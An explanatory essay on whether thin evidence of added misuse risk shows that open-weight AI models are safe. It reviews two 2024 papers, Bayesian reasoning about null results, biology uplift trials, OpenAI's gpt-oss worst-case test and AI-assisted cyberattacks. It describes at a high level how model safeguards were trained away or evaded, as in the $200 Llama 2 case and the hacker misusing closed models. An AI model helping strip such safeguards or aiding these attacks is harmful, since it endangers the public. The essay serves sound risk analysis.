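# Does weak evidence of marginal risk show that open-weight AI models are low-risk?

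## What the two papers claim and what the objection says

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's language model Llama 2 and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a website or programming interface. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether publishing weights makes serious misuse, from fraud to biological weapons, more likely, and whether the law should limit the practice.

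Two papers from 2024 are near the centre of that argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues) proposes a method for judging misuse risk and reports that most of the earlier studies it reviews did not complete every step. *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues), a three-page article in the journal Science, discusses the rules that governments were considering. Nine of its ten authors also worked on the longer paper. Both papers use the term "open foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that others build applications on and whose weights are widely available. Critics reply that a shortage of evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is small.

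### Five properties and two baselines

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties. Access is broader, because restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. For example, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, soon after the company offered them to researchers. Users can customise the model much more deeply, including by training away the refusals the developer built in. They can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital need not send patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw the model, because existing copies keep working and users can pass them on. The developer also does not see, by default, how people use it.

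None of this shows how much harm a release adds. To assess that, the authors use marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline. Their two main baselines are closed models and technology that people already had, such as web search. "Marginal" means "additional", as in economics, not "small". NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that ran a public consultation on open weights in 2024, later adopted a definition with the same two baselines. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure and that a release can lower a risk as well as raise it.

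An open-weight model's marginal risk can look small or large depending on the baseline. Suppose a closed model gives a fraudster real help because its safeguards are easy to get around, and an open-weight model then offers the same help. The open-weight release adds almost nothing compared with the closed model, but a good deal compared with web search. Both measurements are correct, but the comparison with closed models is relevant to a government deciding whether to single out open weights, while the comparison with search matters more to one deciding whether to worry about capable models at all. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed.

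### What the review of seven studies found

The framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place against it, such as spam filters or criminal law. The fourth step is to examine the evidence of marginal risk. In the last two steps, the analyst assesses how easily society could defend against any new risk and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

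Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven misuse vectors, meaning specific ways of doing harm with a model: spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their target), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material. For each, they picked one earlier study that discussed openness, and they found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven. Musser's study of disinformation, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not count the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues' study of pandemic pathogens made no comparison with what a reader could find on the internet.

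The exception was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, in which Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff found added risk. As a baseline, they reported that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated images to the openly available Stable Diffusion models and reviewed the possible defences and their weaknesses.

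"Six of seven" is therefore a narrower result than it sounds. Kapoor and colleagues hand-picked seven studies, one for each vector, and graded how complete their arguments were. A study could qualify for the review without comparing open-weight models with anything. They say that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to demonstrate increased risk. They also limit the method to deliberate misuse, which leaves out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control. The method cannot account for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet, or weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

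### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who cite the two papers tend to conclude that existing studies do not show added risk, that the added risk is low, or that governments should not restrict release yet. These are an evidence claim, a risk claim and a policy claim, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly assert the evidence claim, but in two wordings that are not quite equivalent. Their abstract calls current research "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk", which leaves open whether the risk is high or low. Their introduction calls the evidence for marginal risk weak for several misuse vectors. That is also accurate, but readers who learn that the evidence for a danger is weak will often conclude that the danger is small.

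The paper also makes the risk claim, but in fewer places. Its abstract promises to explain why marginal risk "is low in some cases", and the paper works out one such case in detail, the use of AI to find security holes in software automatically. It judges the current marginal risk in this case low, partly because its authors know of no attackers who have succeeded this way with open-weight models. It also argues from decades of experience with earlier bug-finding tools and from the assumption that defenders will keep better access to the best ones. For NCII, however, it calls the marginal risk considerable. It declines to give a figure or a grade for a larger group of vectors.

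The same group was less precise in a blog post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, where they wrote that the evidence for several supposed risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, "is overstated". Taken literally, this is still a claim about evidence, but it is easy to see how readers took it as a claim about risk.

The policy claim is clearest in a letter to NTIA dated 27 March 2024, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and 19 others signed it in a personal capacity. They wanted substantive requirements for developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence", with an exception for sexual imagery, where they thought such evidence already existed. They also argued that anyone who claims open-weight models pose unique risks must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia and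 closed models. The paper itself is milder. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research first and, once there is less uncertainty, to consider further intervention if the marginal risks prove significant.

How much evidence a government should wait for is a separate dispute, but the case of NCII shows that the authors do not base their policy view on low risk. They think the added risk there is considerable and the harm well documented. They still prefer to act against the websites and platforms that spread the images, because image models need so little computing power that licensing rules aimed at the largest models would miss them. If a critic proved that the marginal risk from some vector was high, that would refute the risk claim for that vector, but much of the authors' case against restricting release would remain.

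### What became of the caveat

The Science article began as a Stanford policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023), which came out before the paper with the six steps. The brief goes through the misuse vectors one at a time and finds that rigorous evidence of marginal risk "remains quite limited". It immediately warns that this "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk", and says that policy needs more rigorous analysis behind it. The conclusion calls the weakness of the evidence striking but does not repeat the warning.

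Science published its version on 11 October 2024. The abstract mentions an "emerging concern" about distinct risks, then turns to the uneven burden that regulation may place on open developers. It includes neither the verdict on the evidence nor the caveat. According to AcaWiki's third-party summary, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, the article still treats the evidence as limited overall, with sexual imagery as the documented exception. That summary also omits the caveat. People who read only the abstract or the summary therefore see the authors' worry about regulation without the sentence that guards against misreading the argument, so the brief is the source to cite for what the authors think missing evidence proves.

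### The objection and the first reply

The strongest form of the objection is that failing to find a risk tells us something only if we looked in a way that would have found it. Six of the seven studies lacked a full analysis, and some made no comparison with a baseline at all. A study that never compares an open-weight model with a search engine won't show a difference between them, however large, so its failure to show one isn't evidence that there is none. The one study that completed every step of the analysis did find added risk. And since nobody can recall published weights, a government that wrongly treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety cannot undo the mistake.

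Few critics have directed this objection at the two papers by name. The clearest example comes from biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in their *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). They cite Kapoor and colleagues with approval on the need to measure marginal risk, and they accept that the small experiments until then had found no statistically significant advantage for people planning a biological attack with a language model. They still call this "cold comfort", because models were improving quickly and none of the experiments had tested a model deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature, or a language model used with specialised software for designing proteins and genomes. Practical barriers were also falling as automated laboratories took over more of the bench work.

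The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's best evidence concerns changes made to models after release. Researchers at MIT spent only $200 on computing to remove the safeguards on virology questions from a version of Llama 2. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data for safety. Within a month of its release, an outside group had trained it further on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infects humans. Tests of the models as released would not have detected either change. The center did not conclude from this that present risk was high. Its researchers thought that current language models gave little help with biological weapons, but they asked the government to plan for models that would give more.

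The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley organisation concerned with losing control of AI systems smarter than people, made a related argument in the same consultation without naming either paper. It argued that no existing method can rule out a dangerous capability, even after training, because users keep discovering ways to get more out of a model. It concluded that developers should release weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm. Like the Johns Hopkins researchers, MIRI thought that the systems of early 2024 probably did not pose catastrophic risks. Neither organisation accused Kapoor and Bommasani of inferring low risk from missing evidence, a charge that applies more to some of their readers than to them.

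The authors first replied when a reader protested online that victims would hardly agree that the risks are low. One of them said there had been a confusion, and that "marginal" referred to a comparison with closed models and existing technology such as the internet, not to a low level of risk. The author added that the risk needed proactive assessment, which was the purpose of the six steps, and granted that open-weight models are hard to monitor.

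This corrects a misreading of "marginal" and agrees with what the brief had said months earlier. The objection still stands, because it never depended on that word. A reader can know what "marginal" means and still infer from "nobody has shown that the added risk is high" that "the added risk is low". Whether that inference is justified depends on how well researchers have looked for evidence of added risk.

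### When silence counts as evidence

The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong as a rule of reasoning, though it warns against a real mistake. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) says biologists forget the maxim when they read a statistically non-significant result as proof of no effect, since the conventional test can only argue against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. *Missing data as data* gives a counterexample to the maxim. If 99% of a town's residents answer a survey truthfully and report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, though much less would follow if only 10% answered. The same article gives a rule of thumb that when an event does not occur in n reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A hundred reports without the event are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and three thousand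 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

Bayes' theorem states the general principle. Let H be the hypothesis that the marginal risk of some misuse vector is high, and let "silence" mean that the available studies and records do not show a high marginal risk. Then:

P(H | silence) = P(H) × P(silence | H) / [P(H) × P(silence | H) + P(not H) × P(silence | not H)]

The strength of silence as evidence depends on two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that the studies and records would have shown a high marginal risk if there were one, so P(silence | H) is 1 minus the detection probability. The false-alarm rate is the chance that they would have seemed to show a high marginal risk when the risk was not high, so P(silence | not H) is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

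In an invented example, someone starts out thinking H is 30% likely, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05. If the detection probability is only 0.2, the probability of H after finding no evidence is (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905, or about 0.27, which is barely lower than before. If the detection probability is 0.9, it falls to 0.03 / 0.695, or about 0.04, and the person has good reason to stop worrying about that vector. The table adds a more worried reader, who starts at 60%.

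| Detection probability | Starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

In the top row, the detection probability equals the false-alarm rate, so a null result carries no information. A study that never compares an open-weight model with a baseline is roughly in this position. The columns also suggest why the dispute has lasted so long. When studies are weak, an optimist and a pessimist can both reason correctly from the same null result and still disagree almost as much as before.

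Real null results, or findings of no statistically significant difference, fall all along this scale. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 such results from a leading medical journal and found that support for "no effect" was strong on average but varied widely, and was generally stronger in studies with larger samples. So two experiments that both report "no significant difference" may deserve very different amounts of trust.

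For open-weight models, the detection probability has to come from experiments that compare people with and without a model and from records of actual misuse, rather than from the seven studies in the 2024 review. There are still few proper comparisons. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still cites Kapoor and colleagues for the point that the added risk over closed models is unclear. H also needs to specify a date, because a careful comparison on the day of release may have an excellent chance of detecting a high marginal risk in the model as it stands, but a poor chance of detecting the risk from the model as users will have modified it a year later.

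## What experiments that find little effect can show

Biology is a good test of how much a null result can show, because several teams have compared people working with and without a language model. The 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues made no such comparison, but it showed that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information is on the internet. They judged that the study left out four of their six steps, and added that information might not be the main barrier to an attack, in which case controls at later stages would do more good.

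The forum essay *Propaganda or Science* argues that anyone who wants to ban powerful open-weight models because of bioweapons should show that the models supply information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lack of this information is a real obstacle to attackers. The essay also checks the biology citations in one policy paper that favoured restrictions. It finds that the evidence consisted of one experiment without a control group and statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data.

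A study without a control group can still justify temporary caution. A model that got its facts about pathogens wrong would be of little use to an attacker, so showing that the facts are right removes one reason for thinking the risk is low. That is weak evidence of added risk, but delaying a release for a few months while someone runs a comparison with a control group requires less evidence than a permanent ban. The essay describes Anthropic's statements as "more than zero evidence", but not as a sound basis for policy. This objection is much stronger against a ban than against a short delay.

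### Two null results from early 2024

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies that did include a control group. One is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. In this study, 12 teams of three people played attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time.

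Mouton and colleagues give no confidence interval, but their published team scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. That is wide, given that scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The researchers thought that differences between team members probably mattered much more than access to a model. They also acknowledged that unconvincing attackers or flaws in the design could have led to a null result even if the models were dangerous. One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on web searches. A null result obtained that way is weak evidence about open-weight models, because their users can train the refusals away.

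In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4, a closed model. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but gave no intervals for the averages in the text.

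Each of the four groups had only 25 people, and OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. OpenAI's chance of detecting an effect of that size was lower, because it ran many tests and applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have given a statistically significant result.

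Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the single test was the right one because the study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI's own discussion supports this argument. The correction makes missing a real effect more likely, and the company wrote that in tests for dangerous capabilities, such a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. Marcus's other two arguments are weaker. He pointed out that biologists did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips landing the same way, but the same biologists did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also noted that four of 25 biologists with the model succeeded at one task, against one of 25 without it, but chance alone would put at least four of those five successes in the model group about one time in six.

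Many readers took the two studies to have found no effect. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although average accuracy had gone up. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both teams might have overstated their results. RAND had concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, but its study had looked only at planning. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a footnote that access to a model "does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack, a sentence in which a statistician and a general reader will understand "significantly" differently.

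### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

Suppose 50 novices attempt a difficult task with a model, 50 others attempt it without one, and nobody succeeds. The observed difference is zero, but by the rule of thumb in the previous section, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Even if the model had raised the rate from 0.1% to 3%, a thirtyfold increase, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no successes in either group. A 3% success rate might be tolerable for a minor fraud, but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

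Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed, so studying rare successes takes many participants. An experiment needs roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%, far more than any of the biology trials so far has had.

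### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had this problem. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the latest closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

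The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Assuming the previous section's false-alarm rate of 0.05, someone who saw a 30% chance that models double the odds should lower it to about 22% after this null result. Someone who saw a 30% chance that models triple the odds should lower it to about 11%.

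The trial's other measures point to some benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them completed the cell culture task, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than one registered in advance. Its upper limit is still the best evidence in any of these trials that the risk was low, because it makes a tenfold effect on such tasks very unlikely for novices using those models. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

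Similar models helped novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for some of them. They compared people who had only the internet with people who could also use several models, mainly closed ones. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that experts had taken. One weakness of the design is that the researchers randomly assigned only 47 of the participants and had the other ten alternate between working with and without models.

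In one set of virology tasks, the models gave no advantage: participants with them scored 0.534 on average, and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, though they also mention refusals by the models and an instruction left out by accident. If the first explanation is right, models help on such tasks mainly by finding and explaining the right source, and the measured benefit depends heavily on how well the comparison group can search.

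The two 2026 results are compatible, because answering questions about biology requires different skills from handling cells. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models may still help with planning despite the trial's null result, but the large effect on written tests doesn't show that novices could carry out the plan.

Developers have also become more worried about their own closed models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials found that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave novices notable help on bioweapons acquisition, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. However, many earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that models could help "people with minimal expertise" create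 biological threats. OpenAI has also treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability, a level it defines as giving novices meaningful help beyond what they could do otherwise. These classifications are partly precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

None of these experiments reports a separate result for a named open-weight model, and the published trials all use the internet as their baseline. They therefore help show whether capable models add risk beyond web search, but not whether open weights add risk beyond closed models. The laboratory trial most closely resembles using an equally capable open-weight model, because its participants did not have to get past safety classifiers.

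### OpenAI's test of a modified gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after trying to measure its marginal risk directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies of the larger version to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks. They imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This partly answers the objection from Johns Hopkins that earlier experiments had not tested models deliberately trained on dangerous material.

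The researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. On tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group found that even the modified version did not reach "High" capability in either field.

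The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so the test probably exaggerates its lead over them, which strengthens the case for release. The comparison with o3, however, may understate the risk that gpt-oss adds beyond closed models. It used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get by working around the safeguards, but attackers would get less from the public version if its safeguards work well. The comparison also relied on automated tests, which cannot measure how much either model would help a person in a laboratory.

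### A baseline that rises with each release

Even an accurate comparison with existing models can mislead when developers repeat it at every release. If ten successive models each give attackers 10% more help than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the tenth model gives about 2.6 times as much help as the model that preceded the series. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones, because nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight model if the accumulated risk proves too high. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, similarly criticize the gpt-oss test, which they say relies on a "moving target".

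For a single decision, though, it makes sense to compare a model with existing ones. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another changes little. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar reasoning in their safety policies, which allow them to relax some protections if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies cases where this reasoning fails. Accidental harms grow with the number of users, and an attacker may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A developer may also overestimate a rival's model, since even its own model's capabilities are hard to measure.

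One way to deal with the problem is to add a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023. The moving baseline shows what one release adds, and the fixed one shows how far the total has risen. Neither measures harm directly, because better defences can keep the risk down while models improve. A fixed baseline would also be useful in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends lighter checks for open-weight models that are well behind the best closed ones. As the closed models improve, a model could qualify for lighter checks even if it is more capable than anything that existed when the rule was written.

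Most developers of open-weight models do much less testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) proposes four practices for evaluating open-weight models and checks whether 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met them. One family met all four, and most met none. If nobody has tested a model in the form an attacker would use, a lack of alarming results is hardly evidence of low risk.

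## What the record of real misuse shows

Researchers can also look for marginal risk in what criminals have actually done. If they find little, critics can reasonably reply that misuse of open-weight models is hard to detect, because people can run the models on their own machines, where nobody keeps a central log of their requests. Running models this way also makes misuse hard to stop. By the Bayesian rule above, a lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence of low risk when the probability of detection is low.

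Kapoor and colleagues accept the premise. They see some chance of monitoring only where people use a model through a company that hosts it, since that company could cooperate with the developer. Four of them, including Bommasani, also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026), which acknowledges that the spread, use and impact of these models are often hard to track, making it harder to study their risks and to weigh their drawbacks against their benefits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month from one website, and users have shared thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away. These counts don't show how many copies went to criminals. Researchers are working on ways to identify which model an altered copy came from, but that wouldn't show what its owner does with it.

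When criminals run an open-weight model privately, their crimes are easier to detect than the model's role in them. A company that loses its customers' data will often find out, but it may never learn whether the thief used a language model, or which one. Developers of closed models, by contrast, can search their logs and publish what they find, as OpenAI did with state-linked hackers in early 2024. A count of published cases will therefore tend to understate the share that involves open weights.

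The authors can reply that they base some of their "low" verdicts on a mechanism, not on logs. For software vulnerabilities, the mechanism is that defenders can use the same bug-finding tools as attackers. In the comments under their 2024 blog post, one of the authors added that language models would favour defence in this way only with investment. An argument like this can be sound without any data on misuse, but it depends on assumptions that can go out of date.

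### The spear-phishing exchange

Under the same post, a reader asked how the authors could see no evidence of marginal risk in spear-phishing when Hazell's 2023 study had shown that language models help people produce such emails at scale. One of the authors replied that Hazell had shown only that models can write the emails, not that the emails get past spam filters and operating system protections. The author added that Hazell had not shown that open-weight models pose more risk here than closed ones, since the developers of closed models might also miss a message that looks innocent.

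The reader expected AI-written emails to get through at least as well as human ones, because more thought could go into each. The authors said this was quite possible but that they made no claim about it. One of them had at first assumed that closed models would be easier to safeguard, but came to the opposite view. The email is malicious because of its link or attachment, which the model is never shown. A model that refused to write any personal, persuasive email would also refuse ordinary requests from marketing departments.

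The reader replied that a company running a closed model can see more than a single email. It can see who is logged in, everything that account has asked for and how those requests compare with other customers'. An account that drafts password warnings in the name of forty different banks looks suspicious, even if each warning looks harmless. If the same person ran a model privately, nobody else would see the pattern.

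The authors are right about the single email, and their point undermines the common assumption that refusals are what make closed models safer. The rejoinder is also right that closed services have another defence, which follows from the authors' own remarks about monitoring. Neither side had figures on how often that defence works.

The nearest evidence is a hacking case. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, against at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of these flags stopped him. The security researchers who reported the case got his files from a computer he was using for the attacks. The case shows that a closed service can miss activity far more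 conspicuous than a polite email. It doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds, because a hacker whom the companies had banned on the first day would not have left such a record.

For spear-phishing, the added risk over closed models remains unknown, and it may be small if services make little use of what they can see. But Hazell's finding gives some reason to expect an increase compared with phishing before language models, because the authors' point about innocent-looking text applies to both open and closed models.

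### Automated vulnerability detection, then and now

Kapoor and colleagues reached their "low" verdict in February 2024 partly because no successful attackers were known. They had seen advertisements for automated bug-finding tools on the dark web, but could not tell whether the products relied on open-weight models. They also assumed that defenders would have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Because they wrote these assumptions down, readers can check them against later events.

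The observation about attackers is out of date. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. In the agency's statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials attributed the rise to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to commercial models). Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. One of the company's analysts said that even older, freely available models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful in skilled hands, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome.

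The most detailed account is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX is a program that lets a language model carry out much of a break-in with little human direction. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it by August. In one campaign they stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

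The 2024 verdict covers only part of what happened in these incidents. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the automated search for vulnerabilities and warned against grouping it with other cyber threats. The recent attacks include that search but also the break-in itself, and they mostly exploit weaknesses that were already known.

### How much of this is due to open weights?

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its user connects it to an outside one. This may be a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, or one that the FBI groups as "open-source or Chinese-origin", such as DeepSeek. The copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled most often used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' capabilities, relatively low cost and lack of visible guardrails.

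That is good evidence about which models attackers prefer, but weaker evidence about open weights, because people can also rent DeepSeek's models online without downloading anything. The price advantage applies to rented models too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares costs at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. An attacker who pays that price to a hosting company is using a service that could keep logs and close accounts, so the missing safeguard is partly the company's choice. Open weights still limit how much one host's safeguards can achieve, because a customer it turns away can go to another host or run the model privately.

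Closed models also account for some of the attacks. The NCSC mentions resold access alongside open models but doesn't say what share of the attacks involved each. Resale also weakens the argument about account monitoring, because the company may not be able to see who is behind the reseller's account. Uren thinks the hacker with 14 victims could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. If so, open weights add little risk of ordinary hacking while closed services allow so much misuse, but they would add more if those services blocked more of it.

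Uren's explanation of why they let so much through is close to a point that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 and that has held up well. A request to find a security hole looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from someone the owner has hired to test the system.

Capable language models now clearly add risk beyond that of the tools attackers had before. The NCSC thinks the new tools work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Open-weight models probably add some risk compared with closed models because they are cheaper and have weak safeguards, but nobody can work out how much from these reports. That would require knowing how many attackers who use DeepSeek would have given up without it, and how many would have bought resold access to something else.

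### Have the assumptions about defenders held?

Defenders still have access to better models, but the gap is small. AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in longer simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that does well there might do worse against a well-guarded company.

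The size of this gap matters to people who defend open weights. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, some commentators called for limits on open-weight models. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from Interconnects, argues in response that a 6 to 18 month delay before open models catch up balances safety well against a thriving open-source ecosystem. It doesn't settle how much defenders could repair in that time. It also estimates that running an open model of that size would take around a hundred specialised chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would exclude most attackers. AISI later measured the delay at six months or less, but warned that its measurements don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos.

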